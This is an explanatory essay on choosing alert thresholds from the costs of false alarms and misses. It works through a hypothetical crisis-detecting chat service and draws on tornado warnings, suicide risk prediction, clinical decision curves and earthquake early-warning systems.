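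The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters nevertheless raised their threshold for warnings to reduce false alarms, although this meant missing more tornadoes and giving people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit.

The tornado figures may not apply to other kinds of alarm. Fatigue is a more immediate problem for hospital staff, who can receive many alarms per shift, while the public seems fairly tolerant of false earthquake warnings. A chat service could lose trust in ways a weather agency can't. A user's friend who has received two mistaken notices might ignore a third, and users might stop writing honestly about how they feel. If users hid their distress, the detector would miss more emergencies at the same threshold.

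### How much good early action does

Even in emergencies where early action clearly helps, the benefit of a correct alarm depends on what people do after receiving it. Black and Ashley (2011) summarize research showing that tornado warnings reduce casualties when they come up to about 15 minutes ahead, with the largest fall in deaths at 10 to 15 minutes. With longer notice, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people decided the warning was false and stopped sheltering.

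The evidence is much weaker for intervening in a suicidal crisis when the person has not asked for help. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which most people who had attempted suicide had considered it only briefly beforehand, so keeping someone safe for a short time could plausibly be enough. But they also cite a California study that found no clear evidence that hospitalization reduced the risk of suicide among people who came to emergency departments after self-harm.

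Coercion may itself cause harm. Coleman (2024), in *Holding the Guardrails on Involuntary Commitment*, cites a study in which patients who felt forced into a psychiatric hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after leaving. Such studies can't fully separate the effect of coercion from the severity of the crisis that led to it. Trials could, but *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* explains that ethical and practical obstacles limit them, and calls for hospitals to collect data systematically instead.

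None of this research tests a short message to a friend whom the user chose in advance. Such a message is far less coercive than a hospital stay and probably does much less harm when sent in error, but it may also do less good. The chat service's operators would have to estimate its benefit from very little evidence, and they should not use an estimate from hospital care.

### Asking people for a cost ratio

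Where data are missing, operators have to rely on people's judgment. They can ask, "How many false alarms would you accept to reach one more person in real danger?" They can then check the answer by asking how likely an emergency would have to be before the person wanted the service to act. Someone who accepts 19 false alarms for each true one should want it to act when the chance of an emergency is at least one in 20. If the two answers don't match, the operator should show the person both and let them reconsider.

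Interviewees need to know what the response is likely to achieve. Otherwise they may assume that every true alarm saves a life and every miss ends in a death. The interviewer should describe a few realistic cases near the threshold and give the best available estimates of benefit and harm. The interviewer should also ask about each action separately, because an answer about notifying a friend does not apply to sending the police.

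A hospital can also check its estimate against its past decisions. A hospital that sets eCARTv5 at 93 instead of 97 accepts about 22 extra false alarms for each extra deterioration it catches. If its doctors say they would accept only five, either the threshold or their stated ratio is wrong.

Professionals with the same job can disagree widely. Of the 424 doctors in the Allegheny County study, one hospitalized only 11% of the people they evaluated, and 46 hospitalized everyone. Some of this variation is chance, because the study required only 15 evaluations per doctor, and some may come from different views of how dangerous a patient is. But doctors probably also weigh the two errors differently. Operators can measure such differences with a standard survey, as Lavie, Lee and Jacobson (2026) did in *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary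 hospitalization*.

Recent events and outside pressure also affect the answers. Two years before the Allegheny County data begin, a man with a history of involuntary hospitalization opened fire at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, killing two people according to news reports that Emanuel and colleagues cite. They believe the shooting affected later decisions about borderline patients. Hospital administrators told them that doctors often feel pressure to hospitalize people, sometimes from exhausted relatives. A doctor who wrongly releases someone may face a lawsuit or bad press, while the harm from an unnecessary stay is much less visible.

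The errors also affect each group differently. Responders lose time to false alarms, relatives may lose someone if the system misses a crisis, and either error can harm the person concerned. In England, the police pressed for fewer visits, while the mental health professionals who arrange compulsory admissions warned that withdrawing officers was unsafe. The dispute doesn't show how much the groups disagree, so operators should put the same questions to clinicians, responders, relatives and users, including people who have been through a false alarm.

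### Ratios for the chat service

The chat service will use a cost ratio of 19 to 1 for notifying a contact the user has chosen and 4 to 1 for sending the police. Both numbers are invented. The first ratio could arise if a correct notice does 19 units of good and a mistaken one does 1 unit of harm. The second could arise if a correct police visit does 40 units of good, because officers can enter a locked home, and a mistaken one does 10 units of harm. Sending the police would then have a much lower ratio even though it helps more in a real emergency.

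Suppose the operators also ask three groups for their own ratios and get these equally invented answers.

| Group | Notifying a chosen contact | Sending the police |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 19 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Relatives of people who have been in crisis | 39 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Users who have been through a false alarm | 9 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

It is better for the operators to use the whole range of answers, from 9 to 39 for a contact and from 1 to 9 for the police, than to average them, which would hide a real disagreement. They can then check whether any decision changes within the range. If a case calls for a notice at every ratio, they don't need to settle the disagreement first. If the decision changes, they know which estimate is worth improving.

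Users could also set the ratio themselves for notices to a contact. When they sign up, they could choose a high ratio if they want a friend to hear about even a slight concern, or a low one if they would find a mistaken notice humiliating. This would work less well for calls to the police, because users can't consent on behalf of the officers or of other people who may be waiting for their help.

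## Calculating a threshold from the costs

The chat service's operators have a cost ratio of 19 to 1 for notifying a contact and 4 to 1 for sending the police. They can convert each ratio into an alert threshold with a few lines of algebra.

Let p be the probability that a conversation is a real emergency, B the benefit of acting on a real one and C the harm of acting on a false one. If the service acts, it has a probability p of doing good worth B and a probability 1 − p of doing harm worth C. It should act when the expected good is greater than the expected harm:

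pB > (1 − p)C

Moving every p to the left gives p(B + C) > C, and so:

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the threshold. With a ratio of 19 to 1 it is 1/20, or 5%, and with a ratio of 4 to 1 it is 1/5, or 20%.

Suppose a conversation has a 10% chance of being an emergency. Notifying a friend does 19 units of good in an emergency and 1 unit of harm otherwise, so the expected good is 1.9 units and the expected harm is 0.9. Sending the police does 40 units of good in an emergency and 10 units of harm otherwise, so the expected good is 4 units and the expected harm is 9. The service should therefore notify the friend but not send the police.

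Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same rule for medical treatment. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) starts with a value for each of the four outcomes. B is the value of a true alarm minus the value of a missed emergency, and C is the value of leaving alone someone who is not in crisis minus the value of a false alarm. Since B already includes the harm of a miss, operators who add a separate penalty for misses count that harm twice.

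### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have long used a version of this rule called the cost-loss model. Someone can pay a cost C to protect against weather that would otherwise cause a loss L, and should do so when the probability of that weather is above C/L. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, protection costs a tenth of the loss, so the user should act when the forecast probability is over 10%.

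The formula looks different because the user pays for protection whether or not the storm comes. Protecting against a real storm therefore saves L − C, and a false alarm wastes C. Putting those values into C/(B + C) gives C/L.

Some warning services have used thresholds that are hard to reconcile with the model. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith discuss a British service that issued early warnings of severe weather at a probability of 60%. That threshold makes sense only if a false warning does one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good, which seems unlikely when precautions are minor and storms are destructive. Roulston and Smith suggest that the public's imperfect compliance with warnings might justify it. A simple version of their model gives a best threshold of about 58%, although they consider its assumptions unsuitable for rare events. Operators who expect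 false warnings to reduce later compliance can include that harm in C, which raises the threshold.

### Where the base rate enters

The formula for the threshold doesn't include the base rate. Keith and Mason (2002), in *The value in probabilities for aerodrome forecasts*, likewise found that the best threshold for an airport forecast depends only on the costs of misses and false alarms. The base rate instead affects the probability p of each case, and therefore how many cases reach the threshold.

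It becomes visible when operators choose a point on the detector's ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (the share of non-emergencies that the system flags). Lowering the threshold moves the system up the curve. The slope of the curve is the gain in sensitivity for each unit of increase in the false-alarm rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best point is where the slope equals:

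(1 − base rate) / base rate × C / B

For notices to a contact, this is 999 × 1/19, or about 53. The service should keep lowering its threshold as long as the extra share of emergencies it catches is more than 53 times the extra share of ordinary conversations it flags. For the police, it is about 250. If emergencies were ten times more common, the figure for notices would fall to about 5, and the service should flag far more conversations, even though the probability threshold would still be 5%.

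A common shortcut is to pick the threshold that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is 1, which would be right for the chat service only if a correct notice did 999 times as much good as a false one did harm. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried the shortcut on data from 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, and got a threshold of 31%. For a patient or doctor whose weighing of benefits and harms justified a much higher or lower threshold, using 31% was worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

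### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a set of alarms does after subtracting the harm. It equals the number of true alarms minus a penalty, which is the number of false alarms divided by the cost ratio. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, according to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Rousson and Zumbrunn trace the underlying idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who applied it to Finley's tornado forecasts in 1884.

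The chat service's 10,890 weekly flags include 900 real emergencies and 9,990 false alarms.

- If it notifies a contact for every flag, the net benefit is 900 − 9,990/19, or about +374.
- If it sends the police for every flag, the net benefit is 900 − 9,990/4, or about −1,598.

The first figure means that the notices do as much good as 374 correct notices and no mistaken ones. The second means that the police visits do more harm than good, so sending nobody would be better. The same flags therefore justify notifying a contact but not sending the police. Notifying a contact for all million conversations would have a net benefit of about −51,600.

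*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick check: net benefit is positive exactly when the alarms' overall precision is higher than the threshold implied by the cost ratio. The chat service's precision is 8.3%, so its net benefit is positive at a threshold of 5% and negative at 20%.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, alongside the results of acting on everyone and on no one. At each point, the threshold determines both which cases the system flags and how heavily false alarms count. *Endothelin-1 in combination with CRB-65 enhance risk stratification in COVID-19 patients* uses decision curves to compare two ways of predicting which patients would need intensive care. At a threshold of 20%, the new model achieved 27% of the net benefit of a perfect one, compared with 7% for the older score alone. At a threshold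 of 5%, the new model achieved 77%.

### Average and borderline alarms

A positive net benefit means that a set of alarms is better than none, but a different threshold might be better. Suppose the chat service's score is calibrated and its current threshold is 1%. The table groups the service's flags by score, using invented numbers.

| Score | Flags | Real emergencies | Precision | Net benefit of notifying a contact | Net benefit of sending the police |
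|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 890 | 450 | 51% | +427 | +340 |
| 5% to under 20% | 3,000 | 270 | 9% | +126 | −413 |
| 1% to under 5% | 7,000 | 180 | 2.6% | −179 | −1,525 |
| All flags | 10,890 | 900 | 8.3% | +374 | −1,598 |

Many flags are much less precise than the 8.3% average. In the lowest band there are 38 false alarms for every real emergency, twice the acceptable ratio of 19 to 1. If the service notified contacts only at scores of 5% or more, the net benefit would rise from 374 to 553. Each week, this would spare 6,820 people a mistaken notice but leave another 180 people in real danger without one.

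In the police column, relying on the average leads to the opposite mistake. Sending officers to every flagged conversation does great harm on average, but the costs alone would justify sending them to the 890 conversations with the highest scores. Operators should compare the threshold with the precision of the cases closest to it. Those who look only at the average may keep a threshold that is too low or abandon an action that would help in the clearest cases.

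### Scores that are not probabilities

This calculation assumes that the score is calibrated, and many detectors' scores are not. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested AI models that screen chatbot conversations for harmful content and found that they tended to be overconfident. Several gave most of their answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Even two of the better-calibrated models had an average gap of more than 10 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy, which is more than twice the 5% threshold.

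A calibrated score can also become inaccurate when the base rate changes. Suppose the chat service's developers calibrated the detector on a test set in which half the conversations were emergencies. A score of 95% in that set means odds of 19 to 1. In the live service, the odds start at 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of 1.9%. The score would have to reach 98.1% before the true probability reached 5%, and 99.6% before it reached 20%. If the operators set the score threshold at 5%, the service would send notices about conversations that were almost certainly harmless.

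Hoessly explains that when scores are too high, the system acts on cases whose real risk is below the threshold, which can make net benefit negative, and when they are too low, it fails to act on people whose real risk is above the threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* finds that errors in the scores matter most for risks near the threshold. Scores that do better than both acting on everyone and acting on no one may still not be good enough. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues describe a poorly calibrated model that beat both policies, though correcting it could still have improved the results substantially.

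### When the ratio is only a range

The three groups that the operators consulted gave ratios from 9 to 39 for notifying a contact, which imply thresholds from 10% down to 2.5%. The groups therefore disagree about whether to send a notice only when the probability is between 2.5% and 10%. For involving the police, ratios from 1 to 9 give thresholds from 50% down to 10%.

The service still has to choose one threshold for notices, and it can compare how each candidate would perform across the range. The table uses the same invented flags as before.

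| Threshold for notifying a contact | Net benefit at 9 to 1 | Net benefit at 19 to 1 | Net benefit at 39 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −210 | +374 | +644 |
| 5% | +368 | +553 | +639 |
| 20% | +401 | +427 | +439 |

A threshold of 5% is the best of the three at a ratio of 19 to 1 and close to the best at the other two ratios. A threshold of 1% gains almost nothing if the relatives' ratio is right and does net harm if the users' ratio is right. With these numbers, the operators could choose 5% without deciding which group's ratio is right.

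*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends averaging a detector's performance over only the relevant range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. This is a sensible way to choose between two detectors, because standard accuracy scores also count thresholds that nobody would use. It is less useful for choosing a threshold when people disagree, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

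### How accurate suicide prediction has to be

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) used this kind of reasoning to estimate how accurate a prediction would have to be before US clinics should pay to act on it. They considered two actions. A safety plan with a few follow-up phone calls cost $96 per patient and, according to pooled trials, reduced suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. They counted an action as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health.

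The phone calls were worthwhile if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and therapy was worthwhile if at least 1.7% would. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios of about 125 to 1 and 60 to 1. Therapy has the higher threshold because it costs so much more, even though it prevents three times as many attempts.

When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed effect of either action, that action needed twice the precision. Halving or doubling the population's suicide risk barely changed the required precision, which for phone calls stayed between 0.77% and 0.81%. But with specificity at 95%, the sensitivity needed for phone calls rose from 17% to 34% when the risk halved, and fell to 8% when it doubled. As in the chat service, the base rate mainly affected how hard the threshold was to reach.

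Their figures also show why borderline cases need separate attention. They estimated the yearly risk of an attempt at 15.4% for the 1% of patients at highest risk, 1.35% for the next 4% and 0.2% for the 5% after that. A perfect model that flagged the top tenth would have a precision of about 2.2%, enough to justify therapy on average. But half of the people it flagged would have a risk of only 0.2%, which is too low to justify even the phone calls.

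Three existing models caught 26% to 48% of cases at a specificity of 95%, so all of them met the standard for phone calls and at least one met the standard for therapy. Later studies, including *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, have used the same standard. But Ross and colleagues recommended only pilot studies. Most of the trials behind their estimates had enrolled people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt, and nobody knew whether the same actions would help outpatients flagged by a model.

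Simon and colleagues, in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care or to one of two outreach programs, delivered mostly through online messages. Over 18 months, 3.27% of patients harmed themselves in both the usual care and care management groups, compared with 3.92% in the skills training group, a statistically significant increase. If an action has no benefit, B is zero and the formula gives a threshold of 100%, and if it does harm even in real emergencies, no threshold can justify it.

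The programs were less intensive than the therapy that Ross and colleagues considered, and fewer than four in ten patients participated actively. Psychiatric News (2022) reported that Simon and colleagues wrote that the results were no argument against trying to identify people at risk. But the results do show that operators can't reuse a value of B from a different action or group of patients.

In *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022) estimated that a tool with a 1% threshold would save England's health service up to £599 per patient. The saving came from a cheaper assessment and from giving fewer patients extra care, which they assumed half of all patients would receive without the tool and a quarter with it. They also assumed that this care would cut the risk of suicide by 10% and that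 its side effects would lower quality of life by 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. For a patient with a 1.7% risk, the reduction in suicide risk is worth less than 0.001 of a healthy year over the one year they studied, compared with 0.05 lost to side effects. On those assumptions, giving nobody the extra care would have been better still. A longer study period would count more of the benefit, but the analysis should have included a comparison with giving no extra care.

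The main dispute is whether clinics should use such predictions at all. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides were among people rated low risk. They would give every patient an adequate standard of care instead. Spittal and colleagues criticize the cost-effectiveness argument on similar grounds, because most people who go on to attempt suicide would get no extra help at the sensitivities that Ross and colleagues found sufficient. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that low precision may be acceptable if a flag does little harm and the response has other benefits. They want researchers to test calibration and net benefit before calling a model useless.

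The threshold rule suggests that each side is right about different patients. Among people who have been in hospital after self-harm, about 16% harm themselves again within a year. In the studies that Spittal and colleagues reviewed, a low-risk rating at best divided the odds by five, leaving a risk of nearly 4%. That is still above the 1.7% at which therapy was worthwhile, so if similar costs apply, hospitals should offer it to all of these patients and a prediction would add nothing. In US primary care, only about 0.17% of patients attempt suicide in a year. Offering therapy to everyone there would not be worthwhile, so clinics need a way to find those at higher risk.

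### The objection to pricing lives

Every threshold implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone states it. This is the usual reply to the common objection that a cost ratio puts a price on human life. A service that acts at a 2% risk treats one correct response as worth 49 false alarms. *External Validation of a Predictive Model for Thyroid Cancer Risk* makes the same point about surgery: a doctor who operates at a 10% risk of cancer implicitly judges a missed cancer to be nine times worse than an unnecessary operation. Refusing to choose a ratio doesn't avoid the problem, because the system still has to act on some cases and not others.

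The reply is right but incomplete. Relatives and users can challenge a ratio of 49 to 1 only if the operators publish it rather than leave it hidden in a setting. The ratio also doesn't have to involve money. Ross and colleagues used dollars because clinics have limited budgets, but in the chat service the ratio compares help for a person in danger with harm to a person who is not.

But the cost ratio implied by a threshold may not be one that anybody holds. US health systems often flag a fixed percentage of patients, such as the top 5%. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* explains that they consider staff capacity as well as accuracy and the effect of the response, so the implied ratio partly reflects how many staff are available. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold is unrelated to the harms and benefits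 of a specific action. For example, *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. The model's decision curve was favorable, but nearly 70% of the patients it rated high risk survived to leave the hospital, so the researchers warned against using the threshold to decide when to limit or withdraw treatment.

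The reply also leaves out rights. In a pure cost calculation, a large enough benefit can justify any intrusion. If police visits became twice as effective, the ratio would rise from 4 to 8 and the threshold would fall from 20% to 11%, so officers could enter more homes on weaker evidence. Someone who thinks people have a right not to face police at their door without good evidence would not accept that. The operators can respect such a right by setting a minimum probability that doesn't fall when the benefit rises, or by ruling out an action when the only evidence is a score. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* takes the second approach to involuntary psychiatric holds, on the grounds that they are too harmful to base on predictions with such low precision, but it allows models to guide less risky help.

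Consent also affects the choice of threshold, even when the expected harm is the same. A user who has chosen a contact and agreed to a 5% threshold has accepted the risk of a mistaken notice, while a user whose friend is contacted without such an agreement has not.

Net benefit also adds up good and harm without regard to who receives them. Prediction models may be less accurate for Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients, according to research covered by Psychiatric News (2021). Suppose the chat detector often misreads one group's way of writing, so that this group accounts for 40 of the 900 true alarms and 2,000 of the 9,990 false ones. The net benefit of notifying contacts is then −65 for that group and about +440 for everyone else. The total is still +374, so an operator who looked only at the total would not notice that the service was doing one group more harm than good.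 The operators should calculate net benefit separately for each group, with a separate cost ratio where the harm differs, as it may for police visits. If the result is negative for one group, they should correct that group's scores or stop acting on them until they can.

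## Alerting before the evidence is complete: earthquakes

The threshold formula compares the harm of a false alarm with the benefit of a correct one, but takes the probability of an emergency as given. In a fast emergency, that probability changes from second to second. Waiting gives the system a better estimate but leaves less time to act on it. Earthquakes are a clear example, because the best evidence of how hard a place will shake comes only once it starts shaking.

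### How a warning outruns the shaking

An earthquake begins when a fault starts to break, and in a large earthquake the break can keep growing for more than a minute. A warning has to go out after the fast first waves are detected and arrive before the slower, stronger ones. The seismologist Mostafa Mousavi explains in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) that this gives people a few seconds' notice, or sometimes a minute or more.

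A warning system has to estimate both magnitude, which is the size of the whole earthquake, and intensity, which is how hard the ground shakes in one place. On the scale used in the United States, an intensity of 3 is weak, 4 is light and 7 is very strong. Most systems estimate the magnitude first and use it to forecast the intensity in each area.

Estimating magnitude early is difficult because the fault is still breaking and a large earthquake starts much like a smaller one. *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude* found that earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 were indistinguishable from one another three to five seconds after they began. Early estimates can also be far too high. The Chinese network that reported a magnitude of 7.7 in Sichuan after five seconds had cut its estimate to 3.7 by the seventh, according to Global Times. Waiting two more seconds would have prevented that false alarm, but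 in a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, the same wait would have used up two of the few seconds people near the fault had to react.

The Los Angeles Times' *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* describes a simulation that shows how harmful waiting for certainty can be. The simulated earthquake starts on the San Andreas fault near Eureka and breaks southward toward San Francisco, about 200 miles away.

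| Time since the start | Magnitude so far | Shaking to expect in San Francisco | Warning time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 6 | Probably too weak to feel | No reason to warn yet |
| About 20 seconds | 7 | At least light | About 48 seconds |
| 67 seconds | 7.7 | Very strong | 8 seconds |

A system that alerts San Francisco as soon as it can forecast light shaking gives people about 48 seconds of warning, compared with eight if it waits until it can forecast very strong shaking. However, the early alert will often be for an earthquake that stops growing at magnitude 7 and shakes the city only lightly.

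Jacobson's *Earthquake Early Warning* reports similar results from a 2018 study by USGS and Caltech. Alerting when shaking reaches 5% of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, could give more than 10 seconds of warning. Alerting at 2%, which people feel as light shaking, could give up to 25 seconds. These are best cases. *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities* reports that when a magnitude 7 earthquake struck off Mendocino, California, in 2024, the longest warnings were about 10 to 40 seconds where the shaking peaked at intensity 6, but 0 to 15 seconds where it peaked at 8.

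A low threshold can't help everyone. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey in February 2023 and compared alert thresholds of intensity 3, 4 and 5. Very close to the epicenter, all three alerts arrived at almost the same time. The threshold matters more for people farther away, who can still be in great danger if the fault keeps breaking toward them.

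### Errors that perfect knowledge would not prevent

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated a system that knows an earthquake's final size and location the moment it begins, to find out how accurate warnings could ever be. They generated 10 million earthquakes at random locations across California, and separately simulated 480,000 years of earthquakes as felt in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. For each earthquake, they calculated the shaking the system would forecast at a user's location, then drew the actual shaking at random from the range that real earthquakes produce.

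About a third of the time, the actual shaking is more than twice the forecast or less than half of it. The shaking varies because earthquakes of the same magnitude release their energy at different speeds and in different directions, and because soft soil shakes harder than rock.

For a user who suffers damage at 20% *g* (very strong shaking), the obvious policy of alerting when the forecast shaking reaches that level caught only 28% of damaging earthquakes, and 31% of the alerts were false. The proportions were similar in all four cities.

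The many misses come from smaller earthquakes. By the rules of thumb that Minson and colleagues cite, an earthquake one magnitude smaller shakes the ground about half as hard but is ten times as common. So for each earthquake with forecast shaking exactly at the damage threshold, there are ten smaller ones at the same distance with forecasts of half that. The larger earthquake has an even chance of doing damage. Each smaller one has only about a one-in-six chance of shaking at least twice as hard as forecast, but on average 1.6 of the ten do damage, and the system sends no alert for them.

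### Which strategy suits which user

The remedy is to alert at a lower forecast than the one that would do damage. How much lower depends on the user's ratio of preventable damage to the cost of acting, which Minson and colleagues call *r*. This is the loss divided by the cost in the weather forecasters' model, and it is always one more than the cost ratio used for the chat service. The share of preventable losses that a warning system saves is:

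share of damaging earthquakes caught × (1 − alerts per correct alert / *r*)

The table gives the error rates that Minson and colleagues found for damage at 20% *g* and applies their formula to three kinds of user.

| Alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Losses saved if *r* = 100 | Losses saved if *r* = 5 | Losses saved if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
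| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |

Someone who only has to duck under a desk has a high *r*, because ducking takes a few seconds and may prevent a serious injury. At an *r* of 100, a low threshold works best. Minson and colleagues calculate that acting on a 5% chance of damage would prevent 80% of losses, even though 79% of the alerts would be false.

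Their example of a lower ratio is a printing company that loses $1,000 if strong shaking jams its presses but can shut them down in an orderly way for $200, so *r* is 5. Even a perfect warning system could save the company only 80% of its losses, because each correct alert still costs $200. The best threshold is 20%, and a 10% threshold is only slightly better than a 50% one.

For a user with an *r* of 2, a 10% threshold is worse than no warnings. Nuclear power plants may be in this position, since an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million and shortens the reactor's life. Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning is a good tool for the plants.

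The study's hypothetical system never sends an alert too late. Real alerts often are late, and a lower threshold makes them earlier, so including time would strengthen the case for a low threshold. But the formula also leaves out any loss of trust after a false alert, and including that would raise the best threshold. Minson and colleagues acknowledge that there was no robust research on what members of the public want from alerts.

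### Alerting below the shaking that matters

Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, tested the same idea on 143 real earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3 on the US West Coast. They defined the target threshold as the level of shaking that people need a warning about, and the alert threshold as the forecast level at which the system sends one. If the two are equal, the alert covers too small an area, because some places outside it will shake harder than forecast. Lowering the alert threshold widens the area, but also sends alerts to people who turn out not to need them. Saunders and colleagues call these precautionary alerts rather than false ones.

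The best alert thresholds in the study gave the longest warnings and kept most precautionary alerts to places where people would probably still feel shaking. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* for extending ShakeAlert to Alaska also distinguishes between target and alert thresholds.

Any one person would get few extra alerts. According to the Los Angeles Times, a typical place in California feels at least light shaking about twice in ten years, and a system with an excellent chance of warning people both times would also send about four false warnings. Its precision would be only 33%, but a resident would take cover unnecessarily only about once every two and a half years, while a hospital nurse whose alarms had the same precision might get four false ones in a shift.

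People who receive a precautionary alert may still think something has gone wrong. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County triggered phone alerts as far away as Oakland and Berkeley, where shaking was minimal. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explained that the alerts went out because the system requires only "weak" shaking to send them.

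### Thresholds for phones, trains and valves

Public systems combine a minimum magnitude with a minimum intensity in different ways.

| System | When it alerts the public |
|---|---|
| ShakeAlert, government emergency messages | Magnitude 5.0 or more, where forecast intensity is 4 or more |
| ShakeAlert, phone apps | Magnitude 4.5 or more, where forecast intensity is 3 or more |
| Japan | Forecast intensity of "lower 5" or more on Japan's scale |
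| Taiwan | Magnitude 5.0 or more with forecast intensity of 4 or more on Taiwan's scale, or magnitude 6.5 or more with intensity of 3 or more |

The ShakeAlert figures come from *Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert 2.0*, which describes the public rollout. Japan and the United States use different intensity scales. Minson and colleagues equate a 4 on Japan's scale with roughly 6 to 7 on the American one, so Japan's alerts require a forecast of much stronger shaking than California's do. Japan also has far more earthquakes, so California's threshold would probably interrupt people there very often.

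Organizations that receive ShakeAlert data directly have more choice about when to act. Train operators have good reasons to choose a lower threshold than the one for phones, because a train needs time to slow down, a derailment could kill many people, and a needless stop causes a delay of a few minutes. A utility that can close a valve automatically and easily reopen it is in a similar position. False alarms also don't make automated systems less likely to respond to later alerts. A public phone alert, by contrast, has to use one threshold for millions of people, some of whom are driving or asleep.

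But automatic action doesn't always justify a low threshold. If closing a valve stops a factory for a day, the factory's operator should wait for stronger evidence than someone deciding whether to duck. *Shakealert Version 3* describes a need to clarify which alerts the system should avoid, and notes that this varies widely by delivery method and sometimes depends on legal constraints.

### When the warning was missing or too weak

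Taiwan lowered its threshold for phone alerts after the magnitude 7.2 Hualien earthquake of April 3, 2024. At the time, the Central Weather Administration sent alerts only to areas with a forecast intensity of at least 4. The agency's seismology director, Wu Chien-fu, told the Taipei Times (2024) that the first forecasts underestimated the earthquake's severity. Under such a rule, a forecast that is one step too low can leave a city without an alert. Later that month, during two days of further earthquakes, many people complained that their phones had given no warning (Lin Pinzon, 2024, *CWA clarifies criteria for national quake alerts*).

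From September 1, 2024, the agency also alerted areas with a forecast intensity of 3 if the magnitude was at least 6.5. In Taipei, where the Hualien earthquake's shaking peaked 16 to 17 seconds after it began, the new rule could have triggered the alert two to three seconds earlier. Wu also pointed out that an intensity of 3 on the ground floor can be 4 on the ninth. There had been eight earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more since 2022, and he estimated the new rule would have added an average of only 1.4 alerts over the same period. The higher minimum magnitude limits the added alerts by excluding the many small earthquakes that produce an intensity of 3 somewhere.

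Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system had a much worse failure in Turkey on February 6, 2023, when two large earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people. The system uses the motion sensors in phones to detect shaking, and sends a quiet notice for light shaking or a loud "Take Action" alarm for stronger shaking. It estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9, but it was 7.8. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 loud alarms for that earthquake and about half a million quiet notices. It struck at 4:17 a.m., when only the loud alarm would have woken people. For the second earthquake, 8,158 phones received the loud alarm.

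A lower threshold would not have been enough. If Google had made every alert loud, about half a million phones would have sounded in the first earthquake, compared with the 10 million that should have. Google's researchers blamed the wrong magnitude estimate on limitations in the detection algorithms. After they changed the algorithm and simulated the first earthquake again, the system sent 10 million loud alarms. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they already knew the right answer. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, reports that the median error in the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. A median reveals little about the rare, very large earthquakes that matter most.

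The system has since had a more successful test in Venezuela, which has no warning system of its own (Boone and Rodriguez, 2026, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*). When two powerful earthquakes struck the country in June 2026, people posted hundreds of videos, some of which showed phones sounding 20 to 30 seconds before the shaking. Mousavi, who also works on Google's system, considers the videos some of the strongest evidence that it worked. However, they can't show how many people the system failed to alert, because those people had no alert to film.

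### When there was no earthquake, or only a distant one

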